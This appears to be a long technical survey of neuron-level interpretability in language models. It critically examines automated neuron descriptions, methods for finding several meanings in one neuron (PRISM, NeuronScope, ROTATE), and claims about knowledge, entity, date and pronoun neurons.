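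Other catalogues have different strengths. The *Neuron Persona Library* concentrates on steering, while the company Goodfire has used AI agents to write descriptions.

A catalogue entry may contain very little information. For example, Neuronpedia's page for neuron 2771 in the first layer of GPT-2 Small has an unscored description by GPT-4 Turbo, which reports no specific pattern and calls the neuron "non-responsive to the given examples". The description also calls it "Neuron 4", probably because of how the prompt numbered its examples.

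It helps to compare a description's score with the score a method could get without the description. Chen examined Neuronpedia's scores for 500 SAE features in GPT-2 Small. The scores came from fuzzing, a test in which a language model reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Passages that didn't activate the feature had an average of 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 for those that did. A rule that classified passages only by counting marks, based on how many the non-activating passages had, was right 96.9% of the time when both kinds of passage were weighted equally. The language models, using the descriptions, were right 83.8% of the time.

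Chen found no sign that the language models were using the number of marks, and didn't show that the flaw had caused features to be ranked incorrectly. The scores may therefore still be useful for comparing descriptions produced and tested in the same way. Comparisons across projects are riskier. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which also studied SAE features, attributes most of the variation in such scores to choices about how to generate and test the descriptions.

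As a control, Chen shuffled the descriptions among 49 of the features, using passages cut at random places so that a model could not predict the peak from its position alone. The model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the right descriptions, and 0.013 when it was given the shuffled ones. The descriptions clearly contained information about the features, although much less than the fuzzing scores might suggest.

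Neuronpedia also shows the tokens that a unit promotes most and lets visitors steer it or run their own text through the model. A visitor who doubts a neuron's "days of the week" label can try "Thursday" with and without "on" before it, then "on Facebook".

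## Finding the several meanings of one neuron

A label such as "days of the week" can be wrong because it leaves out other things that activate the neuron. Three recent methods therefore give each neuron several descriptions. PRISM does this by sorting the passages that activate the neuron into groups, *NeuronScope* by splitting up written explanations of those passages, and ROTATE by splitting up the neuron's weights.

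### Sorting the passages

OpenAI listed neuron 3815 in the last layer of GPT-2 XL as "possibly monosemantic", but Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), found that it responds to much more varied text. Their descriptions include numbers and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles ("a" and "an").

PRISM produces such descriptions in three steps:

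1. Run web text through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens, average the neuron's activation over each excerpt, and sample 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1%.
2. Turn each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning, and sort these vectors into five clusters.
3. Show a language model the 20 excerpts in each cluster with the highest averages, mark the most active tokens, and ask what the excerpts have in common.

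The clusters depend on each excerpt's overall topic, which may have little to do with what activated the neuron. A neuron that fired on every "a" would have excerpts about cooking, football and software, and step 2 would still sort them into five groups. The marked tokens could help the language model identify the common trigger, but it is given only one cluster at a time. Two of neuron 3815's descriptions may also be less distinct than they look, because "a" and "three" fill the same place in "a week" and "three weeks".

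PRISM always makes five clusters, so even a monosemantic neuron gets five descriptions. Kopf and colleagues therefore score how similar the five are, with low scores indicating several meanings. Seven people who labelled the same clusters by hand mostly agreed with these scores. For one polysemantic neuron, their average was 0.40, compared with PRISM's 0.38. This shows that the descriptions fit the clusters, but because the people also started from PRISM's clusters, this comparison couldn't show whether the clustering itself was misleading.

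To test the descriptions, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts for each one. They then measured how often the neuron's average activation was higher on one of these texts than on a random text, which would be 0.5 by chance.

| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Earlier single description (OpenAI for GPT-2 XL, Choi and colleagues for Llama) | 0.64 | 0.59 |

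Comparing the best of five descriptions with a single one unfairly favors the five. The June 2025 version of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* tests the size of this advantage by giving GPT-2 XL's neurons descriptions that belong to other neurons. The best of five still scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's single descriptions. PRISM's real gain is therefore closer to the difference between 0.65 and 0.85, which is still substantial. PRISM's average score is also encouraging, because it means that its five descriptions of a GPT-2 XL neuron are typically about as good as OpenAI's one.

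The results for Llama are much weaker. The average description scored close to chance, and a neuron's five descriptions were often nearly as dissimilar as descriptions from five different neurons. The low scores make it more likely that many of the descriptions are wrong, though Llama's neurons may have many meanings. Llama's neurons are also gated, so positive and negative activations can cancel when PRISM averages them over an excerpt, and PRISM describes only the positive pole.

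These figures come from 60 neurons per model, 20 in each of three layers. The sample is probably small because describing each neuron takes about nine minutes. At that rate, one graphics processor would need more than five years to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL.

### Taking explanations apart

*NeuronScope* starts by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write several explanations of the passages that activate a neuron most. GPT-4o then splits these explanations into separate conditions, each of which should be testable on its own. A clustering program groups conditions with similar wording, without a preset number of groups, and keeps one representative condition from each group.

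The last step revises each representative over up to five rounds. In each round, GPT-4o receives the earlier versions with their scores and proposes eight new ones. As in OpenAI's method, the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

In the worked example, neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, the first explanations mentioned words such as "calculate", the start of comments in computer code, and faulty or incomplete code. GPT-4o split these into 16 conditions, and the procedure ended with six descriptions:

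- isolated symbols such as "#", or oddly placed or empty braces
- the plus sign, especially where it marks an added line in a record of code changes
- the "#" that begins a comment in Python
- code with errors
- unfinished fragments of code
- the first character of a new comment line

Three of the six entries on the list could apply to the same "#" at the start of a comment. Calculation is no longer on the list, although an entire first explanation was about it. The procedure may have been right to drop it as a mistake, but the example doesn't test this. The list is more specific than "programming", but it would be risky to conclude that the neuron has six meanings.

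Revision raised the average correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10 in all 12 layers tested, across Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. In layer 5 of Llama, for example, it rose from 0.453 to 0.508. This supports revision, but it doesn't show whether several descriptions predict activations better than one, because the revised and unrevised descriptions came from the same procedure and had the same number of meanings. Some gain is also to be expected, because the program can try up to 40 new wordings and keep the one with the highest score.

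Neurons averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings each in Llama, and between 2.2 and 2.5 in the other two models. These averages may not apply to ordinary neurons, because the researchers studied the 200 neurons in each layer that fired most often, and a neuron that fires often probably fires in more kinds of text.

### Taking the weights apart

PRISM and *NeuronScope* can find only triggers that occur in their text collections. Avrahamy and colleagues avoid this problem with ROTATE, which projects a neuron's weight vectors onto the vocabulary and looks for meanings in the resulting token scores.

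If a vector represents a single concept, a few related tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should have scores near the average. Kurtosis measures this pattern. For token scores z with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

The fourth power gives extreme scores a very large influence, and subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of a bell curve zero. Suppose a vocabulary has 100 tokens, half with a score of 1 and half with a score of −1. The standard deviation is 1 and the kurtosis is −2. If 98 tokens instead have a score of 0 and the other two have scores of 7.07 and −7.07, the standard deviation is still 1, but the kurtosis is 47.

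Some evidence suggests that neurons with high kurtosis tend to have a single meaning. Earlier researchers had identified neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that each strongly promoted one concept. The median one had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama, and 95% in OLMo. In another OLMo model, kurtosis was near zero when training began and rose sharply early on, so it reflects something the model learned.

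For a neuron's weight vector w, ROTATE looks for a vector v of the same length that makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = −λ × log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first part falls as v's scores become more concentrated on a few tokens. The second part is zero when v points in the same direction as w, and it grows as v turns away. Without the second part, the search could return any direction with high kurtosis, even one unrelated to the neuron. λ sets the balance between the two parts. In trials, a λ of 0.5 produced more distinct directions than 0.1, but together those directions accounted for less of the original vector (63% of its length, compared with 86%).

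Repeating the search from new starting points mostly finds the same direction again. ROTATE therefore masks the tokens that had extreme scores, leaving them out of the next kurtosis calculation, so the next search has to find a direction that gives other tokens extreme scores. On one set of Gemma neurons, 20 searches accounted for 78% of the original vector's length with masking and 19% without it. The main experiments use 50 searches per weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting directions vocabulary channels. Finding them requires no text, but a language model then names each one from its 50 highest-scoring tokens and a few passages that match it.

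Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B has a separate meaning for each sign of its activation. The activation is positive on text about positive and negative quantities, such as an explanation that x − y equals x + (−y), and negative on phrases about delay, such as "it wasn't until 1817". ROTATE found a channel for "negative" and another for "until" in the gate's weights, and channels in w_in that explain the two signs. In the output vector, it found channels that promote "negative" and "positive" when the activation is positive, and others that promote "wasn't", "until" and "wait" when it is negative. For each sign, the neuron's output is therefore related to its input.

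Ordinary vocabulary projection would have missed most channels. In a check of 20 Gemma neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the neuron's own projection, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues present this as evidence that ROTATE reveals something new, but tokens unrelated to the neuron would also have a median rank near the middle of the vocabulary. There is some connection, because the 2.9% of tokens inside the top 200 is far above the 0.08% expected by chance. Most of the evidence for the channels must still come from tests on the model.

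### Removing one channel

One such test removes a channel from the neuron's gate vector w and measures the activations again. For a channel v of length 1, the new gate vector is w − (w · v)v. Avrahamy and colleagues took the 1,000 examples that activated each neuron most strongly and matched each example to the channel that aligned best with the token's vector. Removing a channel brought the activation close to zero on the examples matched to that channel and barely changed the activation on the others.

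The test is somewhat biased toward this outcome. Removing v lowers w · x by (w · v)(v · x), and the researchers had matched each example to the channel with the largest v · x, so we should expect a bigger drop on the matched examples. But the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the drop would be nearly complete or that the other examples would hardly change, so the result is still good evidence that the channels separate different triggers.

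The output side needs a different test, because a neuron adds its whole output vector whenever it fires. The researchers gave the model a prompt in which it repeats words, substituted the vector for the next word to repeat, and recorded what the model wrote. Removing a channel cut the share of that channel's tokens in these answers by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel from the same neuron raised that share by 14% to 24% on average, though the effect varied widely. For neuron 9005, removing the channel for "wasn't" and similar words lowered their share from about 18% to 2%.

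The output channels can therefore be removed fairly independently of one another. But the researchers had to multiply the output vector by 400 to make it about as long as a normal token's vector at the start of the model. The experiment shows which words the model can decode from the vector, and it is weaker evidence of what the neuron contributes to ordinary text.

The names of the input channels are less reliable than one might expect from the ablation results. Avrahamy and colleagues tested each name as described earlier, with 40 matching and 40 unrelated texts. Their faithfulness score is the share of names that pass this test.

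| Model and layer | ROTATE | SAE baselines | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.41–0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.35–0.37 | 0.24 |

The SAE baselines use the 15 features that align best with the neuron's weights. ROTATE does better in every layer, which makes it useful for breaking up a neuron but doesn't show that it is better than SAEs in general, because those SAEs were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to divide a neuron's weights. More than half of ROTATE's names failed in Gemma. Some of the names that passed are probably wrong too, because the random baseline passed at least 17% of the time even though the test used a 5% significance threshold.

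Each score comes from 100 random neurons in one layer. The researchers chose these layers because their weights are easier to express in terms of the vocabulary, but faithfulness stayed well above the random baseline in the other layers they tried. More fundamentally, ROTATE can only find meanings that correspond to groups of tokens, so it would miss, for example, a neuron that tracks a token's position or one that adjusts the model's confidence.

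### Below the strongest activations

A description based on a neuron's strongest activations often fits its weaker ones badly, in image models as well as language models. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), automatic descriptions fitted the 0.1% of images that activated a neuron most, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to the description.

ROTATE's search doesn't use activation strength, so it should be less affected. To test this, Avrahamy and colleagues combined the channel names for each pole of 150 Llama neurons into one description. They then showed a language model a passage that activated the neuron, with this description and Choi and colleagues' one, and asked which explained the activation better. On passages ranked 100 to 500 by activation, the model preferred ROTATE's descriptions in 63% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the layer. This was their largest lead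 over Choi and colleagues' descriptions, which came from the strongest activations.

Another comparison supports the same explanation. Descriptions built from each neuron's 20 strongest passages and its vocabulary projections did about as well as ROTATE's on the top 100 passages but did much worse on ranks 100 to 500. These descriptions also used information from the weights, so their dependence on extreme passages is a likely cause of the drop.

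However, the instructions to the judge probably favoured ROTATE, whose descriptions often list many themes. A description could win if any one of its themes fitted the passage, and the judge was told to ignore themes that didn't fit. For neuron 6946 in layer 22, both descriptions began with sleep, but ROTATE's also listed dreaming, restarting, bursting, hanging and code that filters arrays. ROTATE's description won on a passage of computer code about the name of a host machine.

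A long list of themes is more likely to fit any given passage, and the comparison didn't penalize themes that never activate the neuron, because it used only passages on which the neuron fired. Three graduate students agreed well with the judge on 50 comparisons, but they followed the same rules as the judge.

Longer descriptions didn't always win. For example, neuron 2241 in layer 18 fired on a sentence defining the prose poem. ROTATE's longer description of the neuron listed code, numerical identifiers and word fragments, and it lost to Choi and colleagues' description, "references to poetic forms, styles, or innovation".

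Ranks 100 to 500 are also moderate only compared with the very top. In a collection of two million tokens, about the size the researchers used to name the channels, the 500th strongest activation is still in the top 0.025%. Tigges and colleagues found that most of the neurons' influence in a Qwen model came from the top and bottom 3% of activations, a range more than a hundred times as wide. The result for ranks 100 to 500 is good evidence that descriptions built from the most extreme passages become less accurate quite quickly as activations weaken, but most of the influential activations remain untested.

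PRISM's results cover a wider range of activations but are harder to interpret. In the earlier version of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, descriptions built from the top quarter of activations scored 0.85, the same as those from the top 1%, while those from the lowest quarter scored 0.69. A description scores high on this test when its texts activate the neuron more than random text does. A perfect description of texts that barely activate the neuron should therefore score well below 0.5, so the test can't measure the quality of descriptions of weak activations.

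### When one concept becomes several

A method that looks for several meanings may also split a single broad one. This likely happened with neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. An earlier method described it as responding to the names of certain American cities, including Corvallis, Auburn, Pullman and Stillwater, which are all university towns. *NeuronScope* replaced this with three descriptions: the token "Rolla" (another university town), towns known for a particular institution or event, and any town in the world. Each is broader than the one before, so they look like three guesses about the breadth of one concept, and the single description was probably more informative.

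ROTATE's masking creates a similar risk. It forces each new channel to favour different tokens, but different tokens can express the same idea, so fifty searches of a weight vector may find fewer than fifty meanings. For neuron 496 in layer 18 of Llama, the channels include "instructions", "loyalty" and "control" on the input side, and "follow", "orders" and "submission" on the output side. A reader could reasonably summarise all six as obedience.

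With PRISM, Kopf and colleagues found that increasing the number of clusters improved the best description of each neuron but made the average one worse, because coherent patterns were split between clusters. *NeuronScope* lets the program choose the number of clusters, but this didn't prevent the problem for neuron 12085. *DUNE* (2026), which studies image models, instead groups a neuron's firings by their causes, comparing which units in the previous layer contributed to each firing.

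Researchers could also test whether two descriptions are separate by writing text that fits only one of them. For neuron 12085, they could start with a list of small European towns that have no university. If the neuron fired on most of them, the third description would cover the other two. If it didn't fire, the third description would be wrong.

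## Neurons for historical figures and other named things

As with neuron 12085 and its towns, it can be hard to tell how broadly a neuron linked to a person responds. A neuron that fires on "Barack Obama" might respond to him alone, to American presidents or to names in general, and someone who calls it an Obama neuron could be making any of three claims:

- It fires on his name.
- It fires on him however the text describes him, including as "the 44th president".
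- It carries facts about him, so its output helps the model name his wife or his birthplace.

One of these can be true without the others. For example, a neuron that helps the model answer "Honolulu" might be active for everyone born there.

### Matching neurons to facts

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind single facts in BERT, which has 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons each. They wrote each fact as a sentence with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and measured how much each neuron contributed to P, the probability BERT gave to the right word. For a neuron whose normal activation is a, the score is

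score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(t·a) dt

where P′ is the rate at which P changes with the neuron's activation. In practice, the method raises the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adds up the changes in P. With infinitely small steps, the total would simply be P(a) − P(0). If the right word has a probability of 0.40 normally and 0.34 with the neuron at zero, the neuron scores 0.06.

For each prompt, they kept the neurons whose score was at least 20% of the highest. They then kept only those that recurred across most rewordings of the same fact, which should exclude neurons tied to a particular phrasing. Across 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, while facts of different kinds shared almost none.

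Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right word by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing the neurons with the highest activations instead lowered the probability by only 1.5%, so a strong activation is a poor guide to which neurons matter for an answer. The 29% drop is less surprising, because the score used to choose the knowledge neurons already estimates the effect of zeroing each one.

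These neurons don't seem to represent the subject of the fact. Their average activation was 0.485 on web texts that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on texts that contained only the subject, with a random word blanked out. The neurons for the birthplace of the footballer Cao Yunding averaged 3.58 on a sentence about his birth in Shanghai, but −0.31 on a phrase describing him as a midfielder for Shanghai Shenhua. A neuron can apparently help produce a fact about someone without representing that person. But all these activations were measured at the blank, so they provide little evidence about which neurons were active at the name itself.

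### Facts or word patterns

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, used the same method to look for grammar in BERT. The method selected neuron 1094 in layer 9 for every noun they paired with "these" or "those". Zeroing this neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, as expected of a neuron for the plural. But it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that usually comes before plurals but can describe something singular, as in "scattered rioting". The researchers concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together more than it reflects a rule of grammar.

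Zeroing the grammar neurons also rarely changed BERT's choice of word, flipping at most 5.2% of its choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. When Dai and colleagues earlier tried to replace facts by rewriting the output vectors of about four neurons, the new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases.

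A model often recalls a fact through several paths, so low success rates don't show that the neurons lack factual information. Checking whether a successful edit carries over to other statements of the same fact is more revealing. Niu and colleagues tested this on ROME, a related method that rewrites the weights of an MLP layer. After they edited GPT-2 XL to output Rome as the capital of Canada, it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, its output recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain".

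They argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. The ROME results are good evidence that an edit can change one association between words without changing anything we would call a belief about Canada. They are weaker evidence about individual neurons, because ROME changes a whole layer's weights. Both studies support the narrower claim that a few neurons help produce a particular word in a particular context.

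The method also has trouble finding neurons that are specific to a fact. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) adapted it to multiple-choice questions in Llama 2 7B. On questions from school subjects, changing the selected neurons' activations affected the intended question no more than questions from other fields. Some high-scoring neurons promoted option letters or common words such as "the". When the researchers gave less weight to neurons that recurred across many questions and removed those that recurred most often, suppressing the rest affected the intended question 5.6 times as much as unrelated ones. Evidence that a neuron is specific to one person is therefore convincing only if it includes a comparison with other people.

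### Output vectors that favour one topic

In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2024), Hong, Yu and colleagues started from neurons' output vectors rather than from facts. They projected the vectors in Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B onto the vocabulary and had GPT-4 rate how clearly each vector's top 200 tokens pointed to a single specialised topic. They then reviewed the highest-rated vectors by hand. For example, the output vector of neuron 10513 in layer 20 of the Llama model favours "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Herm", "wand" and "Ministry".

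To check each candidate, they added random noise to its output vector and asked the model ten questions about its topic, plus questions about five other topics. They kept the vector only if the answers about its own topic changed substantially more than the others. This left 285 "concept vectors". Of the 105 in Llama, only 6.7% were for people. The researchers deliberately looked for topics that were easy to locate, so the total can't be used to estimate how many topics or people have such a neuron.

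In a stronger version of the test, the noisy vector was also trained to make the model worse at text about the topic. Agreement between the model's new and old answers, on a scale where 1 means identical, fell to 0.46 for Llama and 0.31 for OLMo. That is a large effect for one vector, but agreement on unrelated topics also fell, to 0.53 for Llama and 0.45 for OLMo. Noise alone was more selective and left answers on unrelated topics almost unchanged.

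Either way, the damage is quite different from setting a neuron to zero. Each neuron's output vector in Llama has 4,096 entries, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a length of about 6.4. The damaged vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.18 with the originals, which implies that the originals were about 1.2 long. Whenever a damaged neuron fired, it would have added a random vector roughly five times as long as its original output vector. This may be why the model, when asked which school Harry Potter attends, produced fragments such as "Harry Pot R P" instead of naming the wrong school.

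The experiment is therefore good evidence that these neurons fire when the model generates text about their topics and rarely otherwise, but weaker evidence that their output vectors contain the facts the model needs. Even the token lists suggest a topic more than a person, since "wand" and "Ministry" relate to the books' setting as much as to Harry Potter himself.

### Two hundred entities in Qwen

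*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct search for neurons that represent particular people and places. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that represents one person. Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025) traces the idea to a joke the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told in a 1969 lecture.

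The researchers chose 200 popular entities, including 48 people and 82 places, and looked for one neuron for each in Qwen2.5-7B. They put each name into prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation on the last token of the name. They converted each activation to z, the number of standard deviations from that neuron's average on 399 general prompts, and computed

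score = (average of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The neuron with the highest score became the candidate for that entity. The formula squares the average, so a strongly negative activation counts as much as a strongly positive one.

The score weights consistency so heavily that a weaker neuron can outrank a stronger one. For example, a neuron with z values of 20 and 24 on two prompts scores 22² / 2 = 242, while one with values of 6 and 6.1 scores 6.05² / 0.05 = 732. The researchers acknowledge that using only two prompts per entity can make the choice of neuron unstable.

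The score also doesn't compare the entity with other entities, so a neuron for presidents, or for names in general, could score highest. This seems to have happened rarely, because the 200 entities have 197 different top neurons. For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

Yona and colleagues tested each candidate neuron by multiplying its activation by factors down to −3 and measuring how well the model recalled facts about the entity. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 cut the recall score for Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed, including 26 of the 48 for people. Abraham Lincoln, Alexander the Great and Queen Victoria have neurons that passed, but George Washington, Mark Twain and Johann Sebastian Bach don't.

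This result shows that the output vector has a fairly specific connection to the entity. The researchers also take it as evidence that the model needs these neurons, but a factor of −3 reverses a neuron's contribution and triples it, which could disrupt recall even if the model didn't need the neuron.

### Recovering facts without the name

The next experiment tested whether the neuron could stand in for the name. The researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave X the average vector of many entities. They moved the neuron's activation from its average value towards its value for the missing entity, and usually well past it. For example, if the neuron averaged 0.1 and its activation for Obama was 2.1, a strength of 8 would multiply the difference by 8 and set the activation to 0.1 + 8 × 2 = 16.1.

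They used two questions for each of the 131 entities that had passed the earlier test. When the name was present, Qwen had the right answer among its top five predictions for 109 of these 262 questions, so they judged the method on those. With X and the right neuron, the answer was in the top five for 63.3% of the 109, compared with 1.8% when they used another entity's neuron or none.

Of the 79 entities in this comparison, 41 passed with one neuron and 42 with up to five. In a separate count based on the probability of the answer, one neuron was enough for 74 of the 131 entities that had passed the first test. That is 37% of the original 200, so the paper's statement that a single neuron works for "most entities" holds only among those 131. The researchers also tried nine strengths from 1 to 200 and kept the best one for each entity, which they acknowledge makes the results optimistic.

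The gap between 63.3% and 1.8% is still strong evidence that later layers can use one early neuron's output to identify an entity. It doesn't mean that the neuron contains the facts, because its output vector is the same whether the question is about a spouse or a birthplace. The rest of the model has to find the answer. Yona and colleagues similarly describe these neurons as access points to facts stored elsewhere.

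Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. Far fewer neurons passed the test in models from other families.

| Model | Neurons that passed the first test, out of 200 | Of those, entities whose facts the model recovered from up to five neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
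| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Llama may spread an entity's identity over more neurons, or the scoring method may be worse at finding the relevant neurons in Llama. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, but they make it risky to assume that a typical language model has a neuron specific to Obama.

### The name and the person

A neuron that responds to a person and not just a string of letters should also respond to other ways of writing the name. Yona and colleagues repeated the search with variants of three names. Most spellings and phrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, number 10941 in layer 2 of Qwen2.5-7B. "FBI" and its full form shared a neuron, and so did "Paris" in several languages and scripts. Different scripts share no letters, so at least the Paris neuron can't depend on one spelling. In the four models from other families, the variants led to the same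 neuron only 30% to 50% of the time.

The published map of all 200 entities suggests that some of the neurons respond to a word in the name. "Helen of Troy" has the same neuron as "Troy", "Atlético de Madrid" the same as "Madrid", and "Empire of Japan" the same as "Japan". The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured the activation at that word. The neuron for Troy and Helen passed the first test for Troy but failed it for Helen, so it is probably a Troy neuron. But names that end in the same word don't always share a neuron, since "Mexico" and "New Mexico" have different ones.

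The study doesn't test descriptions that leave out the name, such as "the 44th president" or "the author of *Dreams from My Father*". Neurons this early in the model might well not respond to them, since working out whom a description refers to probably takes several layers. A later neuron may respond to descriptions of Obama, but this method would favour the early neuron if it responded more consistently to his name.

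There is good evidence that some neurons in Qwen2.5-7B fire on an entity's name and that their output gives later layers access to facts about the entity. For the few names tested, the neurons also fired on several ways of writing the name. It is still unclear whether they respond to a person however the person is described.

### The label "historical figures"

A neuron for historical figures as a class would have to respond to Cleopatra and Dante but not to a living film star, an ancient city or a date. Several published labels seem to describe such neurons, but they mostly belong to SAE features. For one layer of GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia labels a feature in a 768-feature SAE "information related to historical figures and events" and a feature in a 24,576-feature SAE "references to historical political figures". The second feature might be narrower, but GPT-3.5 wrote both labels, and a difference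 in wording between two automatic labels is weak evidence that the features differ.

Another feature of this kind has three descriptions on Neuronpedia that are hard to reconcile. One is "Historical context". Another refers to biographical details of historical figures, especially in art, science and entertainment, and the last to words such as "first", "later" and "particularly", which introduce or emphasise a point.

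All three descriptions could come from the same passages, because biographies are full of phrases like "she later became the first". One could tell them apart by testing the feature on a recipe that contains "first" and "later", and then on a biographical sentence without such words. The page lists no activating passages that would help decide between them. The tokens the feature promotes most, including "newList", "guide" and "Albums", don't support any of the descriptions.

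The closest labels for MLP neurons are broader and no more reliable, and no published MLP neuron appears to have a well-supported "historical figures" label. One Neuronpedia description of neuron 2186 in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small is about people's lives, especially their rise to fame or scandals, while another is just "proper nouns and names". For neuron 2822 in layer 6, one description lists security researchers, professors, authors and anarchists, and another lists "who", "and" and verbs. None of these descriptions has a score.

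The best-studied neurons related to historical figures track dates. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on Llama 2 models to predict the death years of 37,539 historical figures and the dates of artworks and news headlines. They then looked for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. The dot product of the residual stream with these neurons' weights tracked the dates of people, artworks and headlines.

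The activation of neuron 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. When the researchers held its activation at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, a film and a book came out. But when they set the activation to zero on Wikipedia articles, predictions of song and album titles worsened the most, and only a few of the worst cases were dates, so the neuron's effect isn't limited to dates.

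Someone who read only such a neuron's top examples could mistake it for a "historical figures" neuron if those examples happened to be about people from the distant past. But its activation would differ between Cleopatra and Carl Sagan, who are both in the dataset of historical figures.

A model may not need a dedicated neuron for historical figures, because it could combine neurons for simpler properties, such as whether someone is alive. To establish that a single neuron represents historical figures, researchers would need to compare its activations on dead and living people of similar fame, on fictional characters, and on historical events that involve no named person. They would also need to test it on text that describes historical figures without naming them.

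## Neurons tied to causal reasoning and to hallucination

Researchers have also looked for neurons linked to something the model does, such as working out the cause of an event or making up a fact. These labels are harder to test than labels like "French" or "Obama". Text that contains reasoning usually contains many words such as "because" and "so", so a neuron that responds only to those words would fire on much the same passages as one that takes part in the reasoning. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary the words and the reasoning separately. For hallucination, they also have to know whether each answer was true.

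### Who caused it

Some verbs suggest who caused an event, which linguists call implicit causality. Most people continue "Gary scared Anna because" with a reason about Gary, but "Gary feared Anna because" with a reason about Anna. In *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible for this effect in GPT-2 XL.

They gave the model sentence beginnings of this kind and measured its score for the pronoun people would expect minus its score for the other one. On half of the sentences, they estimated each neuron's contribution to this difference by multiplying the neuron's activation by the rate at which the difference changes with that activation. They summed the results and kept the top 5 and top 50 of the model's 307,200 neurons. Then they changed these neurons' activations on the other half, where the unmodified model's average difference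 was 0.60, which makes the expected pronoun about 1.8 times as likely as the other.

| Neurons changed | Lead when set to zero | Lead when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.24 | 1.14 |
| Top 50 | 0.04 | 3.47 |
| 5 random | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 50 random | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The effect held on sentences that weren't used to choose the neurons, and random neurons had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the chosen neurons influence which pronoun the model writes, but it is much less clear that they help the model work out the cause.

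These neurons are unlikely to respond only to the word "because". Such a neuron would promote the same pronoun after "scared" and "feared", which would help in one sentence and hurt in the other, so its total score would be close to zero. They could more plausibly be pronoun neurons. A neuron that promotes "he" whenever earlier layers have identified a man as the referent would score highly, but it would also promote "he" in sentences that don't involve a cause, such as "Gary looked up and saw that".

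The spread of the results fits this explanation. Zeroing the top 5 neurons raised the standard deviation of the leads from 0.39 to 0.72, as we would expect if it shifted the model towards the same pronoun in every sentence. Zeroing the top 50 lowered it to 0.14, so the pronouns were nearly tied in almost every sentence.

Duan and colleagues also had the model guess the gender of invented names such as "Pelcra" and "Pelcrad". Zeroing the top 50 neurons for that task cut the average lead from 0.51 to 0.03. Duan and colleagues don't report how many neurons the two tasks share. A large overlap would suggest that the shared neurons handle pronouns rather than causal reasoning, because guessing the gender of a name doesn't involve causes.

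### Arithmetic in worked solutions

Rai and Yao (2024), in *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens*, studied Llama 2 7B as it solved school word problems step by step. They collected the neurons that were most active during the solutions and kept those whose output vectors promoted words from prepared lists, such as "so", "therefore" and "hence". GPT-4 then judged whether each neuron promoted the intended concept. This left 113 neurons. Of these, 65 promote logical connectives, including one that promotes "therefore", "accordingly" and the French "donc". Most of the other 48 promote words and signs for arithmetic operations.

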